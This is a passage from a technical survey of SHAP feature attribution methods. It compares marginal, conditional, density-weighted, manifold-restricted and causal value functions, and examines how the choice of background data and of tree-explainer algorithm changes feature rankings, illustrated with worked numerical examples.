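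*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) discusses a similar case, the model X₁ + X₃ with 0/1 inputs, where X₂ always equals X₃ but the model doesn't use it. The paper says that X₂ and X₃ would each get more credit than X₁ for the case (1, 1, 1). This appears to be a slip, because if X₁ is independent of the others and 0 and 1 are equally common for each input, the conditional values are 0.5 for X₁ and 0.25 each for X₂ and X₃. The paper's broader point still holds, since X₁ and X₃ play identical roles in the model but get different credit. Conditional values satisfy the symmetry axiom for v but not for the model itself, so they fail what *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls "functional symmetry".

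### The objections of 2020 and the replies

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The marginal version depends on how the model behaves on rows it was not trained on. The conditional version requires further modelling to estimate how the inputs relate to one another, and a decision about which columns count as players. In their example, a sensitive input has a perfectly correlated, non-sensitive twin. Two fairness audits of the same function, one with the twin and one without, would give different numbers for the sensitive input. In the example with a + 1.5b, the numbers would be 0.75 with the twin and 1.5 without it. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that the Shapley axioms suit the task at all.

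Chen and colleagues reply that each version is right for some purposes. This doesn't solve the problem of copied columns, because someone with good reasons to prefer conditional values still has to choose which columns to include. Chen and colleagues see an advantage in being able to include columns the model doesn't use, since these can reveal that the model depends on a sensitive attribute through other inputs. They concede that a simple correlation analysis could also find inputs that stand in for the attribute.

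Another reply is to use causal knowledge: if we know that c is a consequence of b, we can give c no credit, and this copy of b then does no harm. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the results would depend so heavily on what the analyst already knows. Rozenfeld argues, however, that an analyst who leaves out causal assumptions makes implicit ones instead. This seems right, but many analysts still lack the causal knowledge they would need.

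*WeightedSHAP* (2022) accepts the doubt about the axioms and drops efficiency, the requirement that the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the reference. Doubling every SHAP value would break this requirement but leave the ranking unchanged, so for people who only want a ranking, efficiency is not a strong reason to prefer the Shapley formula.

Mase and colleagues, who take the objection to impossible rows most seriously, use a method called cohort Shapley, in which v(S) is the average prediction over real rows that resemble the explained case on the inputs in S. It doesn't run the model on synthetic rows. It needs only a list of predictions, so it works even when the model is secret. But the user must define similarity for every input, and exact computation becomes very slow with many inputs. Inputs the model doesn't use can also get credit, which Mase and colleagues consider desirable.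 They doubt that comparing the methods could settle which is best, because the methods define importance differently and there are no known true values to score them against.

### Weighting the model's output by the density of the data

Two groups have tried to combine the versions by keeping the splices but reducing the influence of unrealistic ones. Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output on a splice by p, the probability (or, for continuous inputs, the density) of that combination in the data. With a single baseline row x′, their value function is

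$$v_{\text{joint}}(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

Joint baseline Shapley multiplies the model's output for each spliced input by that input's probability p, so an impossible splice, which has p = 0, contributes nothing. A variant averages over many baselines. For the pair of equal inputs with baseline (0, 0), the value function v is 0 until both inputs are known and then 1 × 0.5, so each input gets an attribution of 0.25 in all three models.

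Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that meets a set of conditions. One condition, robustness, requires two models to have close values of v if the difference between the models, multiplied by the density, is small everywhere. Neither the marginal nor the conditional version satisfies this. The other conditions resemble the usual axioms, but they apply to the model and the density together. Linearity holds, but an unused input is sure to get zero only if the density doesn't depend on it either. The SHAP values add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), which is not the difference in predictions that most users want explained.

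Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that the method explains the product of the model f and the density p instead of the model itself. Their example has two independent standard normal inputs and the model exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model, so the product depends only on x₂. The method therefore gives all the credit to x₂ and none to x₁, even though the model depends only on x₁. A less contrived problem is that the inputs of a constant model would generally get nonzero values, because some rows are more common than others. Adding a constant to every prediction would also change the values.

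An experiment by Yeh and colleagues fits this criticism, although it used images instead of tables. They removed the pixels with the highest values from 50 images and measured how fast the output fell. The ordinary single-baseline version and the joint version each did best on the quantity it divides up. The single-baseline version did best on the model's output alone, with a score of 0.504 (lower is better) against 0.549 for the joint version and 0.556 for the conditional one. The joint version did best on output times density, with 0.207 against 0.27 and 0.348.

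The method's main advantage over conditional values is speed. It needs an estimate of the density, which Yeh and colleagues got by training a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones. Training the classifier took 74 seconds in the image experiment, compared with 2,976 seconds for the extra model used to compute conditional values.

### Restricting the splices to a region

Taufiq and colleagues propose a simpler rule, ManifoldShap: choose a region Z that contains the realistic rows, discard every splice outside it, and average the model's output over the rest. The general definition uses interventions in a causal graph, but under the assumptions of Janzing and colleagues it becomes

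$$v_Z(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\;\big|\;(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]$$

The region Z can be all points where the density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. In practice, a classifier labels each splice as inside or outside Z, and once it is trained, the calculation takes little more computation than the marginal one. The results stay in the units of the model's output, and the model's behavior outside Z doesn't affect them.

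ManifoldShap keeps linearity, and its values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction within Z. The other axioms hold only under certain conditions. Two inputs with identical roles in the model and equal values are guaranteed equal credit only if the density and Z are also symmetric in them. An unused input is guaranteed zero credit only if Z is a box, meaning that each input's range is fixed regardless of the other inputs. When inputs are correlated, a region that follows the data is a narrow band rather than a box, and an unused input can again get credit because its value helps determine which splices fall within Z.

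Taufiq and colleagues measured this with two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.85. They explained the function x₁, so x₂ should never get the larger attribution if unused inputs should get none. They counted how often it did among 500 cases, then repeated the test after adding 5x₂ to the function outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. This change left the test error at zero.

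| Version | x₂ ranked first, original function | x₂ ranked first, changed function |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |

The formula for two correlated normal inputs predicts 32% for the conditional version and the original function. ManifoldShap does well on this test, but the test treats the original function's marginal values as the truth, so it doesn't show how well ManifoldShap measures the information each input carries.

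The compromise also disappears when one input determines another exactly. Discarding impossible rows fixes the marginal version's problem but brings back the problem with copies. For the pair of equal inputs, the only splices inside the region are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so ManifoldShap gives 0.25 and 0.25 for all three models, as the conditional version does. In the example with the copied column, only splices in which b equals c remain. The values are 1, 0.75 and 0.75, so a again ranks first.

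When the dependence is looser, the result lies between the two versions, at a point that depends on the size of Z. As the density threshold falls toward zero, Z grows and the values approach the marginal ones, which also use off-support inputs. A high threshold excludes more of the model's unreliable outputs but also discards many splices, and Taufiq and colleagues found that accuracy, by their measure, suffers most when the data fill only a thin part of the space. The analyst must choose the threshold, but Mase and colleagues point out that there is no reliable way to tell exactly where the support of the data ends.

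## Can causal knowledge decide how dependent inputs share credit?

Neither the marginal nor the conditional version of SHAP accounts for what causes what. People often know some of the causal relationships, for example that the season affects the temperature and not the reverse. Several researchers have tried to build such knowledge into SHAP values.

### Observing an input and setting it

If you see a thermometer reading 30 degrees, you can conclude the weather is warm, but if you heat the thermometer until it reads 30, you learn nothing about the weather. Observing a variable's value changes what we expect of both its causes and its effects, while setting the value changes what we expect of only its effects. In causal research, do(X = x) means setting X to x.

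Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put this operation into the value function:

$$v_{\text{causal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The calculation needs a causal graph, which has an arrow from each input to the inputs it directly affects. Known inputs keep their values from the case being explained. The software then follows the arrows and draws each absent input from its distribution given its direct causes. The Shapley formula stays the same, so all four axioms still hold for v.

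These causal SHAP values differ from the values the SHAP software calls "interventional". Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the numbers entered into the model, which gives marginal SHAP values. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real-world attribute, so setting the season also shifts the temperature.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already tried changing the orders instead. They keep the conditional value function but average only over the set Π of orders in which known causes come before their effects:

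$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\bigl(v(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi(i))\bigr)$$

Here B_π(i) is the set of inputs that come before i in the order π. Asymmetric SHAP values satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom. Frye and colleagues deliberately drop the symmetry axiom because if one input completely determines another, the two carry the same information and symmetry forces them to share credit equally, even when an analyst would rather give it all to the cause.

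### One prediction under four causal assumptions

Heskes and colleagues compare the versions on a model that ignores one of two dependent inputs. For a numerical example, suppose the model is f = x₂, both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the case is (1, 1). Each cell gives the SHAP values of x₁ and x₂.

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
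|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Each influences the other | 0, 1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.55 |

In the first row, setting x₁ to 1 raises the expected x₂, and so the expected output, from 0 to 0.9. x₁ adds 0.9 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its causal value is the average, 0.45. The asymmetric version counts only the order with x₁ first, which gives x₁ 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for x₂. In the second and third rows, setting x₁ doesn't change x₂, so x₁ adds nothing in either order and the causal values equal the marginal ones. The asymmetric version can't account for a hidden common cause. Neither input is known to come first, so it uses both orders and gives the conditional values.

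The causal and conditional values agree in the first row only because the model ignores x₁. They differ for the earlier model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 2) if x₁ causes x₂. The conditional values assigned most of the credit to x₂, but the causal values are 3.45 for x₁ and 1.55 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first.

### Choosing between causal and asymmetric values

Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. They compared a day in October 2012 with one in December, both with temperatures of about 13°C and predictions of a little over 6,000 rentals. That temperature is cool for October and mild for December. The marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, the asymmetric values mainly to season, and the causal values to both temperature and season. They find the causal explanation the most natural, though they had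 not yet tested it on users. They accept that asymmetric values may be preferable when events follow a clear order in time, because people tend to blame the first cause.

Asymmetric values can change abruptly even when the data and the model stay the same. Suppose the output is 1 if two independent 0/1 inputs differ and 0 if they match. For the case (0, 0), the prediction is 0.5 below average and each input gets −0.25. The analyst then declares that x₁ causes x₂, with an effect of zero strength. Knowing x₁ alone doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ now gets 0 and x₂ gets the whole −0.5. The causal values stay at −0.25 each.

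*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) explains that ordinary Shapley values split the credit for an interaction equally between the inputs involved, while asymmetric ones can favour one of them. When causes are placed first, the cause therefore gets the credit for information that both inputs carry, but the effect gets the credit for whatever the two contribute only in combination.

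Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to both the asymmetric and causal versions, even when the graph is known. In the asymmetric version, a cause never gets credit for what it adds once its effect is known. In the causal version, an effect added before its cause gets credit for a value it partly inherited from that cause. Their example is the output max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ is x₁ plus another random amount between 0 and 1. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the causal version gives them 0.75 and 1.25. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the graph as the players and gives 1.5 and 0.5.

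The example is weaker than it looks because the asymmetric version also gives 1.5 and 0.5, and the reversal depends on using 0 as the reference prediction. Since x₂ is never smaller than x₁, the output always equals x₂, which averages 1. If that average is the reference instead, the causal values are 0.25 and 0.75, and DAG-SHAP gives each input 0.5.

### An input that matters only because of another

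Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study what can be learned from an input about the outcome itself, rather than about a model's output. In their main example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. In the simulated data, 15% of patients have diabetes, which adds 40 points to the reading, and each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4. Breakfast is unrelated to diabetes, yet ordinary Shapley values, calculated from the best possible predictions, are negative for a large breakfast, as if it protected against the disease.

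This happens because breakfast can also explain a high reading. By their formula, a reading of 140 means a 93% probability of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 2% after 100 grams. Breakfast and diabetes are independent until we condition on glucose, which both affect. The resulting association is called collider bias.

To remove it, cc-Shapley observes the input under study and sets the others. With Y for the outcome and the usual Shapley weights w(S), the definition is

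$$\phi^{\text{cc}}_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w(S)\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i,\,do(X_S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S)]\bigr)$$

A glucose level that someone has set carries no information about diabetes, so breakfast gets exactly zero credit. Glucose keeps its credit, including the credit for being more informative once we know what the patient ate. Martin and Haufe prove that an input gets zero credit whenever the graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

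Causal SHAP values lack this property. Breakfast still gets negative credit for large meals, because the model's output responds to it. Asymmetric values give breakfast zero credit, but Martin and Haufe find them inconsistent in other cases. They give X credit when it affects the outcome through M but none when the outcome affects X through M, even though X is informative on its own in both cases.

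Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight inputs and measured how one input's coefficient changed when they added a second input. When the second input was mainly a common effect, observing it moved the coefficient far from its stand-alone value, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. In another simulated diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and cc-Shapley corrected the sign. In real measurements of eight proteins, one protein had slight positive relevance on its own. cc-Shapley preserved this, while the protein's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. The protein result is weaker evidence because the true values are unknown.

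The method's values generally don't add up to the prediction minus the reference. The method also requires two fitted models for every input and every subset of the others, as well as a known graph with no hidden common causes. A value of zero for breakfast would be the wrong answer for a developer, because a good diabetes model has to correct the glucose reading for breakfast and would make worse predictions without that column.

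### Genes and tumour stage

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, applied asymmetric values to 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Their model predicted relapse-free survival from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. Removing the genes lowered its C-index, the share of patient pairs ranked in the right order, only from 0.754 to 0.731. That makes the genes look unimportant, but tumour stage carries some of the same information.

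The researchers assumed that genes affect tumour stage and put no order on the other inputs. They then divided up the C-index above 0.5, the level expected by chance:

| Version | Genes | Tumour stage |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Asymmetric | 0.173 | 0.062 |

Genes rank first either way, but the ratio of their credit to tumour stage's rises from about 1.4 to about 2.8. The assumed order causes this shift, so the shift isn't evidence for that order. The assumption is also questionable because the data measure gene activity rather than inherited DNA, and activity may change as a tumour advances.

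van de Wiel and colleagues chose not to use causal SHAP values because they would have had to say whether the genes' correlations with inputs such as age come from hidden common causes or from mutual influence. They warn against reading their own values causally without further assumptions.

### When the graph is unknown or wrong

In most applications nobody knows the full graph. Frye and colleagues point out that tables can have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and that methods for learning graphs from data vary widely in performance. *Causal SHAP* (2025) nevertheless learns its graph with the PC algorithm, which relies on tests of independence. Such tests cannot distinguish the four causal assumptions in the two-input example, because all four are compatible with the same data. Martin and Haufe recovered graphs from data in their linear simulations, but the algorithm they used requires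 non-normal noise.

A wrong causal graph can do more harm than no graph. Suppose x₂ causes x₁ in the example with f = x₂, but the analyst assumes the opposite. The causal values change from (0, 1) to (0.45, 0.55), and the asymmetric values change from (0, 1) to (0.9, 0.1). The asymmetric values then give 90% of the credit to x₁, which affects neither the model's output nor x₂. Frye and colleagues advise using only causal relationships that an expert has checked.

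Even a correct causal graph of the inputs does not show what causes the outcome. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in the SHAP documentation, simulates customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. Salespeople offer bigger discounts to customers who need the product less, but the data don't record need. The model therefore learns that customers with big discounts tend to leave, and big discounts get negative SHAP values even though discounts slightly increase renewals. Causal SHAP values would not fix this, because they average the outputs of the same model.

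A related method, do-Shapley, uses the outcome itself instead of the model's output, so v(S) is the expected outcome after setting the inputs in S. In the breakfast example, it gives both inputs zero credit because neither causes diabetes. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) offers a faster way to compute these values but doesn't remove the causal requirements. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes a known causal graph that includes the outcome, and allows hidden common causes only if the data still determine every effect in the calculation.

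### What a partial order can settle

Heskes and colleagues have the analyst sort the inputs into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state whether the dependence within each group comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. This doesn't require a complete causal graph. If all inputs are in one group, assuming a hidden common cause gives the marginal values, and assuming mutual influence gives the conditional ones. This supports Rozenfeld's point about implicit causal assumptions.

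If we know only that x₁ comes before x₂, we can rule out the second and fourth rows of the table. We still can't tell whether x₁ causes x₂ or a hidden variable causes both, so the causal value of x₁ could be either 0.45 or 0. Knowing the order is enough for season and temperature, because a hidden common cause is hard to imagine. For obesity and sleep apnoea, another of Heskes and colleagues' examples, a shared genetic cause is plausible and even the order is uncertain.

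With asymmetric Shapley values, ordering the inputs only by group fixes each group's total credit. If the inputs in group U come before all others, their values add up to v(U) − v(∅) and the rest add up to v(N) − v(U), whatever the causal relationships within the groups. Frye and colleagues applied asymmetric values to a model that predicted income from census data. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight inputs. This order is hard to dispute, since a person's job, for example, does not change their age. Sex had a fairly small global symmetric value but the largest global asymmetric value, because it helps to predict later inputs such as marital status, occupation and working hours. The order does not settle how marital status and relationship, two closely correlated inputs in the second group, should share credit.

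*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to more detailed causal knowledge by allowing any partial order of the inputs. It also adds weights that move an input earlier or later within the permitted orders. Varying an input's weight shows how much its credit depends on the order that the analyst left open.

Some questions require an order that reverses the causal one. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which men and women applied to different departments, and men had a higher admission rate. To test whether gender mattered beyond the choice of department, they put department before gender, although gender influences department. The value of gender was then practically zero in the fair data, but clearly above zero in a second dataset where men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. The symmetric values could not distinguish the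 two cases, because both models used gender to some extent.

When experts disagree about the causal order, an analyst can calculate the values under each plausible order. Bucur mentions in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* a study of COVID-19 and socioeconomic differences in the United States that considered three partial graphs. If one input ranks above another under every plausible graph, the analyst can rank the two without resolving the disagreement.

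## How does the choice of background data change the ranking?

Every SHAP value compares the explained case with the background data. A different background can therefore change the ranking, even if the inputs are independent and the model and case stay the same.

### One applicant, four comparisons

Suppose a lender scores risk with the model f = 2x₁ + 3x₂, where x₁ is an applicant's number of open loans and x₂ is their number of late payments in the past year. One applicant has four loans and three late payments, and so scores 17. Students average 1 loan and 2.5 late payments, while homeowners average 3.5 loans and 1 late payment. The Linear SHAP formula (coefficient times distance from the background mean) gives these values:

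| Background | Mean loans | Mean late payments | Reference prediction | SHAP value of loans | SHAP value of late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Homeowners | 3.5 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Half of each | 2.25 | 1.75 | 9.75 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| A single row of zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

The two rankings differ because four loans are a lot for a student, while three late payments are a lot for a homeowner. Both rankings are correct, but each is relative to a different group. The reference prediction is 9.5 for one group and 10 for the other, which gives little indication that the rankings differ.

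With the mixed background, each SHAP value is the average of the values for the two groups, as Herren and colleagues' result on multiple background rows implies. Late payments rank first by a small margin, but loans would rank first if students made up more than about 53% of the background.

Global rankings can change in the same way. With the nine people themselves as the background, age had a global importance of 6.7 in the earlier blood-pressure model and salt had 4. If we instead compare them with a group whose average age is also 50 but who eat only 5 grams of salt a day, the SHAP values for salt become 2, 8 and 14. Their average is 8, so salt now ranks first. In a linear model, a new background shifts an input's SHAP values by the same amount for every case. This preserves the differences between people but can change the average absolute value, which determines the global ranking.

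### Rows of zeros

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) uses SHAP to explain a model that adds four inputs, for the case (1, 2, 3, 4). With a row of zeros as the background data, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With 100 rows drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, which reverses the ranking by absolute size. Geada and colleagues find the second set less intuitive and a poor reflection of how the model works. But they concede that zero is a good reference here only because we already know what the model does with it.

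A background row of zeros is sensible when zero means that something, such as a loan, is absent. It makes no sense for blood pressure, and for temperature the meaning of zero depends on the scale. On a day at 20°C (68°F), switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit would nearly double the SHAP value of temperature in a linear model, even if the model's predictions stayed the same. If the analyst has standardised the inputs to have a mean of zero, the row of zeros is the average row.

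### Averages, cluster centres and one-hot columns

Using the average row as the background gives the same marginal SHAP values as using the full data if the model is linear, but not in general. Suppose the model is f = x², and x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The average prediction is about 0.67, but the prediction for the average row is 0. A case with x = 0 therefore gets a SHAP value of about −0.67 with the full data as background and 0 with the average row.

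A common compromise is to use several averages. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests either a single reference value or a k-means summary, which sorts the rows into k clusters and represents each cluster by its centre. Each centre is the average of its cluster's rows, so it has the same problem with categories as a single average row. If 40% of a cluster has blood group O, 35% has A, 15% has B and 10% has AB, the one-hot columns of its centre hold the values (0.40, 0.35, 0.15, 0.10).

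Rounding the centres doesn't solve this. Interpret-Community's *gpu_kmeans module* is a faster version of what appears to be the same function. Its documentation describes an option that rounds each column of a centre to the nearest value in the data, to give discrete inputs valid values. But the combination of values across columns may still be invalid. In the blood-group example, all four shares are below a half, so the centre becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), a person with no blood group. This happens whenever no category has a majority in the cluster.

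With dummy encoding, the error is harder to spot. Suppose the analyst leaves out the column for AB, so that zeros in the other three columns mean AB. A cluster with 45% O, 45% A, 5% B and 5% AB rounds to (0, 0, 0), so the whole cluster counts as AB. Turning the rounding off wouldn't help if the model is a decision tree that splits these columns at 0.5, because the tree treats any share below a half as 0.

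A random sample of real rows avoids the problem, and there may be little reason to prefer a summary anyway. Geada and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts Californian house prices, using three different backgrounds: 100 random rows, 100 cluster centres and all 16,512 training rows. The three sets of SHAP values were very similar. But that dataset's inputs are almost all numeric, so the comparison is a weak test for tables with many categories.

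### How many rows are enough?

Random background samples differ from one another, and small ones differ more. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood tests. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size, from 100 to 1,000 rows, and used each background to explain the network's predictions for the same 13,476 admissions.

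To compare two rankings, they split each into quarters and calculated two scores, both of which equal 1 when the rankings are identical. The lenient score depends only on whether the same inputs appear in the same quarter. The strict score depends on whether the same inputs are next to each other in the same order.

| Background rows | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
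| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

A hundred background rows were enough to tell roughly which inputs matter most, but even 1,000 did not make the exact order stable. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle. With 1,000 rows, the strict score was 0.657 for the top quarter, 0.476 for the second and 0.818 for the bottom. The middle may be less stable because its inputs have similar importances, so small errors can swap them.

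Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many background rows as the computing budget allows, up to the whole training set. They tested only one dataset and one type of model, and the number of rows needed will depend on how close the features' importances are. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct for sampling the wrong population, such as using students as the background for a question about homeowners.

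### When the population is uncertain

The exact make-up of the relevant population is often unknown. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) examines how much a ranking can change across the populations that fit the available data.

They illustrate the problem with a model that has three 0/1 inputs x, y and z, and that accepts a case if at most one of them is 1. The explained case is (0, 0, 0), and the inputs are independent. The model treats all three inputs alike, but their SHAP values depend on how common a 1 is in each. If p is the probability of a 1, the SHAP value of z is

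$$\phi_z=\tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y)$$

Suppose x and y are each 1 in half of the background rows. If z is 1 in three quarters of the rows, its SHAP value is 0.25, and x and y get 0.19 each. If z is 1 in only a quarter of the rows, its value falls to 0.08, and x and y get 0.15 each. The ranking of z drops from first to last because a zero in z contributes less to acceptance when zeros in z are common.

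Cifuentes and colleagues used real Californian housing data with 20,640 rows and eight inputs. They turned every input into a 0/1 variable, splitting the numeric ones at their averages, and trained a decision tree to predict whether prices were above average. To simulate uncertainty, they drew five samples of a given size, calculated the share of ones for each input, and took the median share plus or minus one standard deviation as the plausible range.

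The SHAP values are highest and lowest when every share is at one end of its range. With eight inputs, the researchers had 2⁸ = 256 such combinations to check, and they checked them all for 20 randomly chosen cases. When each sample contained 12.8% of the data (about 2,600 rows), the full ranking still depended on the choice of population for 10 of the 20 cases. With samples half that size, the top three inputs could change for 4 of the 20.

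These counts are somewhat pessimistic, because a case counts as sensitive if even one extreme combination changes its order. In one case, with samples of 0.4% of the data, median income ranked above closeness to the ocean in only 4 of the 256 combinations. However, the ranges cover only sampling error within one dataset, not the larger question of whether the dataset describes the right population. The method also assumes that the inputs are independent.

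Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical because each added input doubles the number of combinations. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that finding the extremes is NP-complete even for decision trees, so no known method is fast in every case. For most tables, analysts will have to recompute the ranking for a few plausible backgrounds instead.

### Comparing with the opposite outcome

In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the key factors behind the decision. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, argue that the background should match the question such an applicant is asking, and they compare four options:

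- The whole training set shows how the applicant differs from people in general, including others who were rejected.
- People with the opposite label in the data, such as those who repaid their loans, include some whom the model would reject.
- People with the opposite prediction are all accepted by the model, but may have little in common with the applicant.
- The nearest people with the opposite prediction show why the model rejected this applicant but accepted similar ones.

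The choice of background data can change the sign of a SHAP value. Suppose an applicant's income is above the average for all applicants in the training set but below the average for similar people who got a loan. Income seems to help the application when the background is the training set, but counts against it when the background is the similar people who got a loan.

Albini and colleagues recommend the last option and call the method Counterfactual SHAP. They also add a direction to each input, because a SHAP value alone doesn't show whether the applicant should raise or lower that input. For example, if the neighbours' average income is higher than the applicant's, the advice is to raise income.

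Tests of Counterfactual SHAP used boosted-tree models on two sets of loan data and one of wine ratings, with the 100 nearest rows that had the opposite prediction as the background. For up to 4,000 rejected cases in each dataset, the tests simulated a person who changes only the top few inputs in the suggested directions until the prediction flips. The size of the change was measured by how far each input had to move through the ranks of the training data. In all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to smaller changes more often than larger ones when compared with each of the other three backgrounds.

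The methods differed in their directions as well as their backgrounds. Counterfactual SHAP had directions tailored to each case, while the other methods used one direction per input for everyone, based on the input's correlation with the outcome. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may come from its better directions. Like the earlier test on LendingClub data, the simulation also lets people change one input without affecting the others.

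When inputs are dependent, using near neighbours as the background probably also reduces the number of off-support inputs the model has to predict, because splicing two similar rows usually produces a more realistic combination than splicing two very different ones. But the background, and so the reference prediction, then differs from case to case. Averaging these values into a global ranking would mix many different comparisons and make the result hard to interpret.

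### What tree explainers do without background data

The SHAP software calls the original TreeSHAP, which uses the training counts stored in the tree instead of background rows, "path-dependent". Let T be a tree whose first split sends n_L of its n training rows to the left branch T_L and n_R to the right branch T_R, and let T_x be the branch that the explained case follows. The value function is

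$$v_{\text{path}}(S;T)=\begin{cases}v_{\text{path}}(S;T_x)&\text{if the split uses an input in }S\\[4pt]\dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v_{\text{path}}(S;T_L)+\dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v_{\text{path}}(S;T_R)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The algorithm repeats this step at every split until it reaches the leaves. If the inputs are independent, it gives the marginal values for the training data. If they are dependent, the result can change with the order of the splits.

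Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) show this in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* with two trees that compute the same function. The function has two inputs, and its output depends only on their signs. The table gives the output for each combination of signs, with its share of the data in brackets.

| | x₂ negative | x₂ positive |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ negative | 2.03 (33%) | 1 (27%) |
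| x₁ positive | 2.03 (1%) | 2 (39%) |

The first tree splits on x₂, and then on x₁ only if x₂ is positive. The second tree splits on x₁ and then on x₂ in both branches. For a case with x₁ negative and x₂ positive, both trees return 1. The average output is 1.74.

Suppose only x₁ is known in the first tree. The algorithm can't follow the split on x₂, so it weights the two branches by their training counts. 34% of the rows have a negative x₂ and an output of 2.03, and the other 66% lead to the split on x₁, where the known value gives 1. The result is 1.35. If only x₂ is known, the algorithm follows the positive branch. There, 27 of every 66 rows have a negative x₁, so the result is 1.59. The same steps in the second tree give 1.57 and 1.40.

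| Method | v if only x₁ is known | v if only x₂ is known | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, first tree | 1.35 | 1.59 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, second tree | 1.57 | 1.40 | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.35 | 1.40 | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Conditional, either tree | 1.57 | 1.59 | −0.38 | −0.36 |

(The conditional row assumes that the sign of each input carries all its information about the other.)

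Ranked by attribution size, x₁ comes first in the first tree and x₂ comes first in the second. The rankings differ because, as the middle columns show, each tree uses a marginal expectation for one input and a conditional expectation for the other, and the two trees swap which input gets which. If the input at the first split is known, the algorithm follows one branch, and the counts further down cover only rows that match the known value. If that input is unknown, the algorithm weights the branches by their overall counts, even though the other input may make one branch much more likely.

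The ranking differs between the trees for at least the 27% of cases in this region. The trees' first splits are almost equally good by the usual criteria, so a slight change in the training data could change which tree the algorithm produces, and therefore the ranking.

Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent values do not, in general, approach either the marginal or the conditional values as the training set grows. The counts stored in a tree may also lack the information needed to compute the marginal values. For example, the first tree never splits on x₁ when x₂ is negative, so its counts don't show how often x₁ is negative overall.

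CatBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, by default builds trees that use the same split across each level, so their leaves form a complete grid. For such trees, Filom and colleagues derive a formula that uses the leaf counts to compute exact marginal values for the whole training set, without any background rows. The standard path-dependent algorithm doesn't use this formula, so its values can still differ from the marginal ones, as they do for the second tree above, which has this symmetric structure.

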